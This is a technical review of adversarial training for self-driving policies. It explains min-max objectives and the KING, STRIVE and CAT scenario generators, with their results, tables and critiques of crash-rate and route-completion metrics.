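# Adversarial training of self-driving policies on generated worst-case scenarios

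## How a driving policy is trained against generated dangers

In adversarial training, self-driving software practises in simulated traffic situations that another program has built to make it fail. The software being trained, called the driving policy, is a learned program that turns what the car observes into steering and acceleration, or into a planned path. The car it controls is called the ego vehicle. The other program, the generator, alters the behaviour of nearby road users, for example by making a car in the next lane cut in late. The hope is that a policy trained on many such dangers in simulation will handle the rare ones on real roads better.

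### Why recordings are not enough

Very little goes wrong in recorded driving, the obvious material for a policy to learn from. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, released the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which holds 574 hours of traffic from six US cities in 20-second segments. They note that vehicles usually drive straight at constant speed, so they had to search a far larger store of recordings for merges, unprotected turns and close passes.

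By a rough calculation, such a dataset should contain fewer than one police-reported crash. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of about 2.1 such crashes per million miles in the United States. At a guessed average of 25 miles per hour, a car that records for 574 hours covers some 14,000 miles and would be expected to have about 0.03 crashes. The sensors also record other road users. The dataset's 7.64 million tracks average about 7 seconds each, or roughly 15,000 hours in total, and even if all of that were driving at the same speed, the expected number of crashes would stay below one. The estimate is crude because the researchers picked segments for their interactions and many small crashes never reach the police, but no plausible correction would yield enough crashes to train on. Severe crashes are rarer still. Waymo, the robotaxi company, estimated in June 2026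 that a typical human driver would have about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta.

Recordings also can't show what would have happened had the car braked a second earlier, which a learner needs to find out. A simulator, a program that computes how vehicles move and whether they collide, can show this. It runs one scenario at a time. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines a scenario as a static environment (road shape, signs, lights), the starting conditions of the moving objects, and their behaviour over time.

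The simplest way to simulate other road users is log replay, in which they repeat their recorded movements. Log replay takes little computation, and it is realistic as long as the ego vehicle does roughly what the original car did. But the replayed cars don't respond to the ego vehicle, so if it brakes where the original car kept going, the car behind may drive into it. Some simulations therefore use reactive traffic, in which simple rules make the other cars keep their distance.

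Replay alone only reproduces the same uneventful traffic, so a generator has to make it more dangerous. Ding and colleagues classify generators by the information they use. Data-driven generators sample from recorded traffic or from a model fitted to it, while knowledge-based generators apply rules written by experts. Adversarial generators use the driving system's own behaviour to search for situations in which it does badly.

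### Imitation, reinforcement and reward

A policy can learn to drive by imitation. The training algorithm gives it recorded observations and adjusts it until its output matches what the human driver did. This works well in situations like those in the data, but Ding and colleagues warn that an imitating model can behave unreasonably and unpredictably in others. A policy trained only on uneventful driving has no example of what to do half a second before a crash. Generated dangerous scenarios do not fill this gap by themselves, because imitation also needs someone to demonstrate the right response.

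Reinforcement learning needs no demonstration. The policy drives in the simulator, receives a score at every step, and the algorithm changes it so that the expected total goes up. Everything then depends on the score, or reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, write a typical one as

$$R = d - \eta c$$

where $d$ is the progress toward the destination in that step, $c$ is 1 if the car hits something and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets how heavily a crash counts. The expected sum of these rewards over one drive, or episode, is the return, $J(\pi, f)$. Here $\pi$ is the policy and $f$ stands for how the traffic around it evolves.

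In MetaDrive, the light open-source simulator that Zhang and colleagues use, the default reward increases with distance gained along the lane and drops by 10 for leaving the road, but by only 1 for hitting another vehicle. If distance is in metres, a collision cancels the reward for just one metre of progress. Most of the deterrent must therefore come from crashes ending the episode, because the policy then loses the reward for all the progress it could still have made.

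Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes average reward over the traffic the policy encounters. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) point out that a policy can therefore have a high expected reward even when the penalty for failure is large. If a crash carries a 100-point penalty and happens once in 10,000 episodes, it lowers the average by only 0.01 points, so training does very little to remove it.

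### The min-max objective

Adversarial training replaces the average with the worst case:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\; J(\pi, f)$$

The inner minimization holds the policy fixed and searches for the generated traffic $f$ in the set $\mathcal{F}$ that gives the policy its lowest return. The outer maximization searches for the policy that makes this lowest return as high as possible.

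Suppose a brisk policy scores 50 points in ordinary traffic and 10 under the worst attack, while a hesitant one scores 35 and 20. Training on ordinary traffic favors the brisk policy, but the min-max objective compares only worst-case scores, so it favors the hesitant one even though that policy scores 15 points lower in ordinary traffic.

What the policy learns depends on which movements $\mathcal{F}$ allows. If it allows any movement, the generator can box the ego vehicle in and ram it, so every policy scores equally badly and there is nothing to learn. If it allows movements that are avoidable but that no driver would make, the policy learns to guard against traffic it will never meet. Zhang and colleagues therefore require $\mathcal{F}$ to match realistic traffic. The usual tool is a traffic prior, a model of how likely each movement of a road user is in ordinary traffic, which steers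 the generator away from very improbable manoeuvres. The dangers that matter are themselves improbable, so the limit must be loose enough to allow more than ordinary driving but tight enough to prevent unavoidable ramming.

### From robots to cars

The method came to driving from robotics. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to walk, hop and swim while a second learned program, the adversary, pushed at their feet or bodies. The adversary's reward was the negative of the robot's, which made the training a zero-sum game. Solving such a game outright is intractable, so the researchers trained the robot's policy for some rounds with the adversary held fixed, then trained the adversary with the policy held fixed, and repeated.

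On most of the tasks Pinto and colleagues tested, the resulting policies coped better than ordinarily trained ones when the robot's mass or the floor's friction changed. With no disturbance, the best adversarially trained policy scored higher on two of five tasks (on the two-legged walker, 5,854 against 5,418), slightly lower on two, and the same on the last. The researchers also warned that a policy can overfit to an adversary that never changes, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the task from being done. Both warnings apply directly to cars.

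Ma and colleagues applied the method to driving. Their ego vehicle had to keep or change lanes on a straight three-lane road with no other traffic. The adversary disturbed the vehicle's steering and acceleration by up to 20% of the maximum, and a "collision" meant leaving the road. Under strict zero-sum training, the policy sometimes became too conservative, and sometimes it failed early and never recovered. The adversary also tended to apply the largest allowed disturbance all the time, and the policy overfitted to that.

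Their remedy was to give the adversary a bonus for staying below full strength. Early in training, when weak pushes are enough to upset the policy, the bonus makes them the better choice. Stronger pushes become worthwhile only once the policy can withstand weak ones. The researchers also trained each side against the other's average past behaviour instead of its latest version, and the combination produced the most robust of the five policies they compared. Most of the other adversarially trained policies did worse than the ordinary one on both safety and efficiency. The ranking is weak evidence because it rests on one network per method and the researchers had tuned the size of the bonus. The failures are more informative, since overcaution and overfitting both appeared even with no other cars on the road. Later work also departs from a strict zero-sum game. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous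 Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the adversary its own reward and adds constraints to the policy's training.

*Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, 2019) introduced other cars as attackers. One or two learned vehicles shared a simulated coastal road with a rule-based driver and tried to make it crash or arrive late. The driver never learned, so this was only the generating half of adversarial training, but it shows why plausibility needs enforcing. A single attacker with no other goal made the driver fail in 98% of 1,000 episodes. The attacker also failed in 98% because it simply drove into its target, and a developer can't use failures like that.

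Wachi then gave the attacker a personal reward for keeping to its path and reaching its own destination quickly, which it would lose if it collided. With this change alone, the driver failed in only 5.4% of episodes, compared with 3.4% among well-behaved cars, so the attacker had very few failures to learn from. Wachi therefore stored failed episodes separately so that training used them more often, and credited each failure to the vehicle and the moments that had contributed to it. The driver's failure rate rose to 78.1%, while the attacker's stayed at 2.8%. In one example, the driver hits a rock without the attacking car hitting anything.

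### Once round the loop

A generator of this kind and a policy that learns can form a closed training loop. CAT generates new attacks while the policy learns, and one iteration goes roughly as follows.

In each round of training, the program draws a recorded scene at random, such as one in which an oncoming car waits for the ego vehicle to pass and then turns left. The generator keeps the first second as recorded and proposes possible paths for the oncoming car, each with a probability from the traffic prior. It compares these with the paths the ego vehicle has recently taken in the same scene and picks one that is both fairly likely and likely to cause a collision. Here that might be the same left turn, begun two seconds sooner. The simulator resets, the policy drives the altered scene, and the learning algorithm uses the rewards to update the policy. The program stores the path the policy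 just drove, so the next attack on this scene is based on how the policy currently drives.

This is closed-loop adversarial training. In the open-loop alternative, the generator builds all its scenarios before training starts. That saves computing time, but the scenarios become less useful as the policy improves. Once the policy has learned to yield to the early left turn, replaying that scenario teaches it little, and the fixed set has no scenarios built to target its new weaknesses.

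### What the measurements mean

Researchers usually test the trained policy on scenarios held out from training and report its crash rate and route completion. The crash rate is the share of test scenarios in which the ego vehicle collides. Route completion is the share of the planned route that the vehicle covers before the episode ends.

Route completion is a poor measure of overcaution because a crash normally ends the episode, so avoiding crashes can raise the score even if the policy drives too slowly. For example, a policy that finishes the route in 80% of scenarios and crashes halfway in the other 20% has an average route completion of 90%. If adversarial training eliminates the crashes but makes the policy so slow that it runs out of time after 95% of the route in every scenario, the average rises to 95%, even though the policy now gets less far in four out of five scenarios. Detecting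 this overcaution requires looking at crash-free episodes alone, or at speed and travel time in ordinary traffic.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, if the policy always heads for its destination and any crash ends the episode, minimising the policy's return amounts to finding likely traffic that makes it crash. An attack generator can then search for collisions and ignore the rest of the reward. But this assumes that the policy never stops and waits. If an attack leaves the ego vehicle standing at a junction for eight seconds, the policy loses most of its return, yet a generator that counts only collisions will not search for such attacks. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) makes a similar objection and introduces a system called ADV-0, which scores attacks by the policy's whole reward instead.

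Crash rate has a blind spot too: it treats a comfortable pass and a near miss, a dangerous encounter that ends without a crash, as the same success. Time-to-collision separates them. For one car following another, Ding and colleagues give it as

$$\mathrm{TTC} = \frac{X_L - X_F - l_L}{v_F - v_L}, \qquad v_F > v_L$$

where $X_L$ and $X_F$ are the positions of the leading and following cars, $l_L$ is the length of the leader, and $v_L$ and $v_F$ are their speeds. A car doing 15 metres per second, 20 metres behind one doing 10, has four seconds. The lowest value in an episode indicates how close it came to a crash. When the follower is no faster than the leader the formula gives no value, and crossing paths need a variant of it.

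### What can go wrong

Ding and colleagues end their survey with difficulties that recur in later work. Generated scenarios usually represent worst cases, so a policy trained on them may become overcautious, waiting, braking or crawling more than the real risk justifies. Training also needs a curriculum, a rule for which scenarios the policy trains on and when. The difficulty and category of scenarios are hard to choose when ordinary driving dominates the data and some kinds of danger rarely appear in it. The policy may also overfit, learning to handle the attacks its generator produces most often without learning to drive safely when danger takes another form. These problems are hard to separate in practice, because a policy that brakes for everything can have a low crash rate against an unfamiliar attacker without having learned to tell a dangerous car from a harmless one.

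## KING and STRIVE: training on crashes that an expert could avoid

In early systems, researchers took a trained driving policy, generated a batch of a few hundred situations in which it crashed, and used them to repair it. The best-known examples are KING and STRIVE, both presented at conferences in 2022. Both had to check whether a better driver could have avoided the crashes, because a policy that learns by imitation needs a successful example to copy.

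*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) uses CARLA, a widely used city-driving simulator. Its main policy, AIM-BEV, receives a top-down picture of the lanes and other vehicles ahead and to the sides. It outputs the next four points for the car to pass through, and a controller turns these into steering and throttle. The policy had learned by imitating 12.6 hours of driving by a rule-based program. On benchmark routes with mostly sparse traffic, it crashed about 2% of the time.

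### Bending a path into a crash

A KING scenario lasts 20 seconds, divided into 80 steps of 0.25 seconds. It starts as ordinary traffic, with one, two or four other vehicles on routes that pass close to the ego vehicle's. The generator can change the steering and throttle of each of these vehicles at every step, so a scenario with four of them has 640 adjustable values.

The kinematic bicycle model treats a car as if it had one front and one rear wheel, and calculates its next position, heading and speed from the current ones and the two commands. A car in this model can't slide sideways or turn on the spot. The formulas are differentiable, so one can calculate how far the car's position at step 50 would shift if it steered slightly further left at step 20.

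The search minimises a cost with three parts:

$$C = \min_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} d(s^0_t, s^i_t) \;+\; \lambda\,\phi_{\text{col}} \;+\; \gamma\,\phi_{\text{dev}}$$

The first part is the average gap $d$ between the ego vehicle (vehicle 0) and whichever attacking vehicle $i$ stays closest to it over the $T$ steps. The term $\phi_{\text{col}}$ rises when two attacking vehicles come within 1.25 metres of each other, and $\phi_{\text{dev}}$ rises as they approach the edge of the road. The weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ scale these penalties.

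In each round, the program simulates the whole scenario with the policy driving and computes the cost. It then works backwards through the bicycle model to find how each command affected the cost, and adjusts each command slightly to lower it. An attack succeeds only if the ego vehicle crashes while the attacking vehicles stay on the road and don't hit each other.

An attacking vehicle's steering affects the gap in two ways. It moves the attacking vehicle, and it changes what the policy sees, which may make the policy brake or swerve the ego vehicle. An exact gradient would include both effects, but KING leaves out the second, which requires differentiating through the policy's network and the renderer, the program that draws the policy's view. KING ignores the policy's reaction only when calculating which way to shift the commands. The policy still reacts in every simulation, so if it brakes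 to evade an attack, the next round starts from the new positions.

This shortcut lets KING attack policies whose renderer provides no gradients. One such policy, TransFuser, drives from camera and lidar (laser-ranging) data and crashed in at least 80% of scenarios. Each round takes 1.9 seconds with the shortcut and 3.3 seconds with the full gradient. With three minutes of computing per route, Hanselmann and colleagues found crashes in 82.5% of 240 scenarios with the shortcut and in 79.2% without it. They suspect that the part of the gradient that the shortcut omits matters more once a policy is robust. That seems plausible, since an attack then has to account for the policy's evasive moves.

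Black-box methods, which try different commands and look only at the resulting objective value, did worse. The best succeeded in 68.3% of scenarios. Even random search succeeded in 66.7%, a sign of how brittle the policy was.

### The expert as filter and teacher

Hanselmann and colleagues turned crashes into imitation data using the same kind of rule-based program that had originally been used to train AIM-BEV. Their *Supplementary Material for KING* (2022) explains that this expert gets information about vehicles within 30 metres directly from the simulator. The information doesn't include what those vehicles will do next, so the expert projects their paths as if each kept its current steering and throttle. It projects one second ahead on open road and four seconds ahead in junctions. If a projected path overlaps its own, it brakes to a stop.

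To repair the policy, the researchers kept the attacking vehicles' paths fixed and let the expert drive in its place. If the expert also crashed, they discarded the scenario. If it avoided a crash, they recorded what the policy would have seen at each moment, paired with the points the expert then drove through, and used these pairs as the new training data.

Collecting the expert's demonstrations therefore also filters for solvable scenarios, those that at least one driving policy could pass without a crash. If the expert completes a scenario without crashing, the scenario is solvable. With four attacking vehicles, the expert avoided about 76% of the crashes that KING had produced. A failed drive doesn't prove that the crash was unavoidable, because the expert responds to danger only by braking. The filter therefore also discards crashes that a driver could avoid by swerving or accelerating.

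An earlier system, *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021), guaranteed a safe path without an expert program. It altered recorded traffic and rejected any attacking path that would collide with the path the human driver had taken. The recorded drive therefore remained safe and could serve as the training target, but the human never saw the attack, so the demonstration contains no reaction to it.

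### What the repair achieved

After filtering, Hanselmann and colleagues had around 300 scenarios and held out a fifth for testing. The critical data made up about 8,000 training samples, compared with 91,000 from ordinary driving. Each training batch was 60% ordinary and 40% critical data, so each critical sample appeared seven to eight times as often as an ordinary one.

KING tested the repaired policy on its held-out scenarios and on 82 short routes through busy junctions in a CARLA town that the training data did not cover. Each route included a hand-made scenario in which several vehicles enter the junction at once.

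| Data used for the repair | Crash rate, held-out KING scenarios | Crash rate, hand-made scenarios | Route completion, hand-made scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 100% | 17.5% | 93.9% |
| Ordinary only | 57.1% | 19.5% | 95.7% |
| Critical only | 28.6% | 6.1% | 91.9% |
| Both, mixed | 28.6% | 8.1% | 94.4% |

The original policy crashed in every held-out scenario because the researchers had kept only scenarios in which it crashed. Further training on ordinary data alone lowered the crash rate to 57%. The attacking vehicles repeat fixed paths that fit the old policy's timing, so a policy that reaches the junction half a second later may miss them. The fair measure of what the critical data added is therefore the drop from 57% to 29%.

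The hand-made scenarios are better evidence, because nobody had fitted them to this policy and additional ordinary training didn't help with them. Crashes fell from about 14 of the 82 routes to about 7, while the expert crashed on 3. The original training data already included hand-made CARLA scenarios, though, so the policy may have already seen similar dangers. The researchers also repeated the tests three times but report no repeated training runs, so we can't tell how much the result depends on a lucky training run.

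*AdvSim* also shows why tests of adversarial training need a control. A driving system called P3 crashed in 32.0% of the generated scenarios before adversarial training and in 17.7% after it. But the rate also fell to 21.1% when Wang and colleagues instead trained P3 on ordinary recordings and then on difficult ones, without any generated attacks.

The KING results show little sign of overcaution. Training on critical data alone lowered route completion by two points, and adding ordinary data reversed the drop. On a separate benchmark of long routes in dense traffic, the driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for crashes and traffic violations, rose from 35.4 to 38.8. The standard deviations were 1.6 and 3.0, so this is weak evidence of improvement, but ordinary driving didn't get worse. But neither measure records speed. The expert normally drives at 4 metres per second,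 about 14 kilometres per hour, so a policy that imitates it is already slow. The experiment can't show whether the same training would make a policy overcautious at normal city speeds.

### STRIVE: searching inside a traffic model

KING's cost function keeps the attacking vehicles on the road but does not otherwise make them drive like ordinary traffic. Hanselmann and colleagues show cars drifting into the opposing lane or changing lanes for no apparent reason. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) addressed this with STRIVE, which searches for attacks inside a learned model of traffic.

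The model was trained on nuScenes, a dataset of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. It predicts the next six seconds of movement from the previous two. It represents each vehicle's future as a latent vector, a list of 32 numbers. One network estimates how likely each vector is, given the road and the recent traffic. Another, the decoder, converts all the vehicles' vectors into paths jointly, so that the vehicles respond to one another. The decoder also passes every movement through the bicycle model to keep the paths physically possible.

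STRIVE changes the latent vectors instead of the steering and throttle. It starts from vectors that reproduce a recorded scene and adjusts them to bring some vehicle closer to the ego vehicle. Penalties discourage unlikely vectors, large departures from the recording, and collisions among the other vehicles. The search also picks its own attacker, by giving each vehicle $i$ at each moment $t$ a weight:

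$$\delta^i_t = \frac{e^{-\lVert y^i_t - \hat{y}_t \rVert}}{\sum_{j,k} e^{-\lVert y^j_k - \hat{y}_k \rVert}}$$

Here $y^i_t$ is the vehicle's position and $\hat{y}_t$ is the ego vehicle's. The vehicle and moment closest to a collision get most of the weight, so the search concentrates on them. The same weights also reduce the penalty on unlikely movement for the vehicle likely to hit the ego vehicle. Rempe and colleagues reduced it because the traffic model had learned from recordings without crashes, so a strong penalty made crashes hard to generate.

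STRIVE attacked a planner that chooses the ego vehicle's path by hand-written rules and provides no gradients. STRIVE therefore gives the ego vehicle a latent vector too, and keeps adjusting it so that the decoded path matches the planner's actual path. The search can then differentiate through the decoded path, which at the end of the search differed from the planner's by 1.23 metres on average.

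After the planner crashes, STRIVE runs a second search for a likely path without a collision. It keeps the other vehicles close to their attacking paths and adjusts only the ego vehicle's vector. The search covers eight seconds instead of six so that the path doesn't end just before another crash. If the search fails, STRIVE discards the scenario.

STRIVE made the planner crash in 27.4% of just under 500 suitable scenes, compared with 1.2% of the same scenes unaltered. The second search found a way to avoid 86.8% of these crashes. To see what the traffic model contributed, Rempe and colleagues built a simpler generator that changed one vehicle's accelerations directly, as AdvSim does. They compared the two on 139 scenes in which both generators had caused a crash with a car that replayed its recorded path. STRIVE's attackers accelerated half as hard, and 83.5% of its scenarios had an escape,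 compared with 73.4% for the simpler generator.

The "solvable" label is only approximate. Rempe and colleagues checked it by running the planner with many different settings. On average, 29.8% of settings avoided the crash in scenarios where the second search had found an escape, and 11.8% did in scenarios where it had not. So scenarios labeled solvable tend to be easier, but some of the others are solvable too. Some scenarios may also be wrongly labeled solvable, because the second search works on the whole path at once and can use the attacker's future moves. In one example, the ego vehicle escapes by not entering a roundabout, before there is any sign of danger. A policy that learned from such an escape might learn to wait at roundabouts for no visible reason. KING's expert can't use future information this way because it sees only the present.

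### Tuning a planner on its crashes

Rempe and colleagues improved their planner by tuning its settings, rather than by using the escapes as demonstrations. The planner considers possible paths along its lane and picks the one that gets furthest with an acceptably low estimated risk of collision. The researchers tried 432 combinations of settings, such as top speed, maximum acceleration and acceptable risk, and kept the one with the fewest crashes.

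When tuned on ordinary scenes, the planner crashed in 4.6% of ordinary test scenes and 68.6% of generated ones. Adding generated scenes to the tuning data raised the first rate to 6.0% and lowered the second to 51.4%. The planner also accelerated harder in ordinary traffic, at 2.29 metres per second squared instead of 1.96. Worst-case training thus made this planner too aggressive in ordinary driving rather than too cautious.

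The researchers then gave the planner two sets of settings, one for ordinary driving and one for danger, and trained a network to choose between them based on the last two seconds of traffic. The crash rate returned to 4.6% in ordinary scenes and was 54.3% in generated ones. An idealised switch given two seconds' warning of each crash did no better. The percentages for generated scenes would be consistent with 24, 18 and 19 crashes in a test set of only 35 scenarios, so small differences between them mean little.

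The test set also left out every scenario in which all combinations of settings failed. Some combination could therefore pass each remaining scenario, yet the best single combination still crashed about half the time. Many of the excluded scenarios were head-on collisions or collisions from behind, because the planner could not change lanes. More tuning won't fix that, since the planner has to be programmed to change lanes.

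### Where a fixed batch runs out

Wang and colleagues tested how well attacks built for one driving system work on another. Attacks built for P3 made it crash in 32.0% of scenarios, while attacks built for three other systems made it crash in only 7 to 14%. A policy also changes during training, and the ordinary-data control in KING shows that even harmless changes to the policy can stop old attacks from causing crashes. A low crash rate on the old attacks therefore doesn't show how many crashes a new search would find.

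Closed-loop training avoids this problem, but STRIVE is too slow for it. Zhang and colleagues timed STRIVE at about 153 seconds per scene, or nearly 18 days for 10,000 scenes processed one at a time. The policy trained in closed loop with their faster system, CAT, crashed in 28.2% of attack scenarios, compared with 37.0% for one trained on a fixed batch. That batch targeted the recorded human drives rather than an earlier version of the policy, so staleness alone doesn't explain the difference.

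The expert also limits what the policy can learn, and fresh attacks would not change that. KING's policy can learn to brake in time but not to swerve, because the expert never demonstrates swerving. The policy also has less information than the expert, which receives the speeds of other cars while AIM-BEV receives only a single still image. If a car is waiting at a junction in one scenario and speeding into it in another, the two images may look the same even though the expert brakes in only one scenario. The policy must then respond the same way to both, and a training mix rich in dangerous scenarios pushes that response toward braking.

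A policy trained by reinforcement learning can discover swerves and other manoeuvres on its own. But without the expert's drives, nothing automatically removes unavoidable crashes from training, so later systems need another way to filter them out. AlignADV, for example, trains its generator to favour solvable scenarios.

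## CAT: generating new attacks while the policy learns

A generator that runs inside training must build an attack for almost every episode, and STRIVE is too slow for that. KING's search needs the equations of vehicle motion, which Zhang and colleagues point out may not be available in model-free reinforcement learning, where a policy learns without them. Another generator, CausalAF, needs a person to describe the causes and effects in each kind of scene, so it had been tested on only three scenarios.

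CAT (closed-loop adversarial training) chooses an attacking path from a list instead of searching for one. A ready-made predictor proposes 32 paths for the attacking vehicle, and the program ranks them with a simple calculation. The only input it needs from the policy is a record of the policy's last few drives in the same scene.

### The three parts of the score

Let $X$ be the map and the first second of recorded movement, $Y^{\text{att}}$ the attacking vehicle's path over the next eight seconds, $Y^{\text{ego}}$ the ego vehicle's path over the same time, and $C$ the event that they collide. CAT looks for the attacking path that is most probable given that a crash happens. Bayes' rule gives

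$$P(Y^{\text{ego}}, Y^{\text{att}} \mid C, X) = \frac{P(C \mid Y^{\text{ego}}, Y^{\text{att}})\; P(Y^{\text{ego}}, Y^{\text{att}} \mid X)}{P(C \mid X)}$$

$X$ drops out of the first factor because the two paths alone settle whether the cars touch. The denominator is the same for every candidate path, so it can't affect the ranking. The remaining factor, the probability of both paths together, splits into the probability of the attacking path and the probability of the ego vehicle's path given the attack. Adding up over the ego vehicle's possible drives gives the score:

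$$S(Y^{\text{att}}) = P(Y^{\text{att}} \mid X) \sum_{Y^{\text{ego}}} P(Y^{\text{ego}} \mid Y^{\text{att}}, X)\; P(C \mid Y^{\text{ego}}, Y^{\text{att}})$$

The first factor is the traffic prior, the second is how likely the ego vehicle is to follow a given trajectory in response, and the third is whether the two vehicles then collide.

The split holds for any two paths. Zhang and colleagues add the assumption that the ego vehicle reacts to the attacking vehicle but not the other way around. This lets the generator fix the attacking path before the episode starts.

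### From formula to algorithm

The predictor, DenseTNT, estimates where a vehicle is likely to end up and fills in a path to each likely destination. CAT uses the probability of destination $i$ as the prior $p_i$ of the path that leads there.

A predictor of this kind would predict the ego vehicle's motion poorly, because it learned from human drivers and a half-trained policy doesn't drive like a human. CAT therefore keeps a buffer of the policy's last five drives in each scene. It weights each drive $j$ by $q_j$, the product of the probabilities that the policy gave to the actions it took.

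The collision factor is plain geometry. For each pair of path and drive, the program compares the outlines of the two cars at every time step and notes the first step $k_{ij}$ at which they overlap. The score becomes

$$S_i = p_i \sum_{j=1}^{5} q_j\, \alpha^{k_{ij}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.99$$

and a pair that never touches adds nothing. The discount $\alpha$ is there because predictions become less certain further ahead. At ten steps per second, a collision at the end of the eight seconds counts about 0.45 times as much as an immediate one. This also suits the min-max objective, since an early crash costs the policy more of its reward. But it favours attacks that leave the policy little time to react.

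For example, take three candidate paths and two equally likely ego drives:

| Candidate path | Prior | Collisions with the two drives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0.6 | None | 0 |
| Turns early | 0.3 | One, at step 20 | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.123 |
| Cuts in sharply | 0.1 | Both, at step 10 | 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5) × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.090 |

CAT picks the early turn, even though the sharp cut is more dangerous. It would pick the sharp cut only if that cut's prior were above about 0.136.

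Suppose the policy learns to yield to the early turn. Its new drives gradually replace the old ones in the buffer, and once no stored drive collides with the early-turn path, that path scores zero. If the sharp cut still collides with a stored drive, CAT uses it next. The attacks can therefore become less ordinary as the policy improves, without an explicit rule for raising the difficulty. If no candidate collides with any stored drive, CAT uses the path that comes closest to a collision, according to *SEAL* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2024).

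In practice, the attacks fit the current policy less closely than the formula implies. The formula is based on the ego vehicle's response to each candidate path, but CAT uses stored drives, which are responses to earlier attacks. CAT therefore counts a collision if the old drives crossed the path of the early turn, even if the current policy would brake for it.

The oldest of those five drives is about 2,000 episodes old, because training draws from 400 scenes at random and each scene comes up about once every 400 episodes.

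The weights can also be very uneven. If each action in one drive is 5% less probable than the corresponding action in another, the difference compounds to a factor of about 60 over 80 steps. A single drive can then determine almost the entire score, which loses some of the benefit of storing five.

### Attack success and speed

Zhang and colleagues took 500 scenes with complex interactions from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and held out 100 for testing. The attacker in each scene was another vehicle that the dataset labels as relevant to the ego vehicle. In examples on their project page, a car that went straight in the recording turns left at the intersection instead, and another brakes suddenly on a highway.

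The researchers attacked three drivers: a replay of the recorded human drive, the rule-based driver IDM, and a policy already trained by reinforcement learning. They compared CAT with STRIVE and M2I. M2I predicts how two vehicles interact, and the researchers adapted it to produce attacks. The percentages are the share of scenes that ended in a crash.

| Generator | Recorded drive | Rule-based driver | Trained policy | Seconds per scene |
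|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 34% | 14% | – |
| M2I | 47% | 41% | 19% | 0.41 |
| STRIVE | 85% | 82% | 66% | 153 |
| CAT, one stored drive | 91% | 71% | 62% | 0.66 |
| CAT, five stored drives | 91% | 86% | 69% | 3.34 |

M2I predicts the ego vehicle's response from human driving, and against the trained policy it did barely better than no attack. This supports CAT's use of the policy's own drives. Storing five drives instead of one helped against the rule-based driver and the trained policy, but made no difference against the recorded drive, which never changes. The rule-based driver crashed in a third of the scenes even without an attack, so the 86% overstates the attacks' effect.

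At these speeds, CAT would take between two and nine hours to generate 10,000 attacks. Its lead over STRIVE may be smaller than the table suggests. In *Adv-BMT*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) timed STRIVE at 9.5 seconds per scene, so 10,000 attacks would take it a little over a day.

Later tests also found lower success rates. Liu and colleagues attacked 500 randomly chosen Waymo scenes, and CAT caused a crash in 47% of them. STRIVE's rate also fell, to 53%, so these scenes were probably harder to attack. *CtRL-Sim* (2024) ran CAT on 3,577 scenes with two labelled interacting vehicles and a replayed ego vehicle, much like the original test. Only about 60% ended in a collision, and random selection doesn't explain that result.

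The traffic prior doesn't guarantee that attacks look human either. In *CtRL-Sim*, 24 people compared CAT's attacks with those from the paper's own generator in 271 pairs of scenes. They found CAT's attacking vehicle more realistic in 69 pairs and the other generator's in 123, with 79 ties.

### Training on recordings, a fixed batch and new attacks

Zhang and colleagues used the other 400 scenes for the training experiment. The policy received its own speed, heading and steering, the direction of the next two checkpoints on its route, and 72 simulated laser readings with a range of 50 metres. It learned from scratch with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

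The researchers compared four kinds of training traffic. The first was the unaltered recordings. The second used simple rules, without a traffic prior, to bend the attacking vehicle's path across points on the ego vehicle's route. The third was the fixed batch of attacks on recorded human drives, and the fourth was CAT in closed loop. For the attack tests, CAT generated new attacks against each finished policy in the 100 held-out scenes.

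| Training traffic | Crash rate, ordinary traffic | Route completion, ordinary traffic | Crash rate, CAT attacks | Route completion, CAT attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% | 63.5% |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% | 56.7% |
| Fixed batch | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% | 63.5% |
| New attacks during training | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% | 67.6% |

Closed-loop training reduced crashes by about a third compared with training on recordings, both in ordinary traffic and under attack. These differences are several times the reported spread of one to two points. The table's figure for the fixed batch's route completion under attack is probably a copying error, because both the figure and its spread match those of the recordings-only policy to two decimal places.

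Training on rule-based attacks made the policy overcautious. It crashed less often than the policy trained on recordings but completed ten percentage points less of its route in ordinary traffic. Closed-loop CAT avoided more crashes without this loss, which suggests that training on plausible attacks harms ordinary driving less than training on arbitrary obstruction.

Route completion stayed about level, but fewer crashes should have raised it. If a crash cuts off half the route on average, 6.5 fewer crashes per 100 scenes should have raised average completion by about three points, but it fell by 0.4. With spreads of about two points, this could be chance, but the policy may also have started to fail in other ways. When Stoler and colleagues retrained CAT with a different learning algorithm, crashes in ordinary traffic fell from 21% to 15% of scenes, while driving off the road rose from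 28% to 36%.

The policies did learn more than braking. In the examples Zhang and colleagues show, the trained policy overtakes a car that slows down ahead and changes lanes early when another cuts in. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often the policy drives this way.

### Are new attacks better than a fixed batch?

In this experiment they were, both under attack and in ordinary traffic. But the fresh attacks also targeted the policy instead of a human driver. The experiment didn't include a third batch, built once against a partly trained policy, which would have separated the effect of changing the target from the effect of generating fresh attacks.

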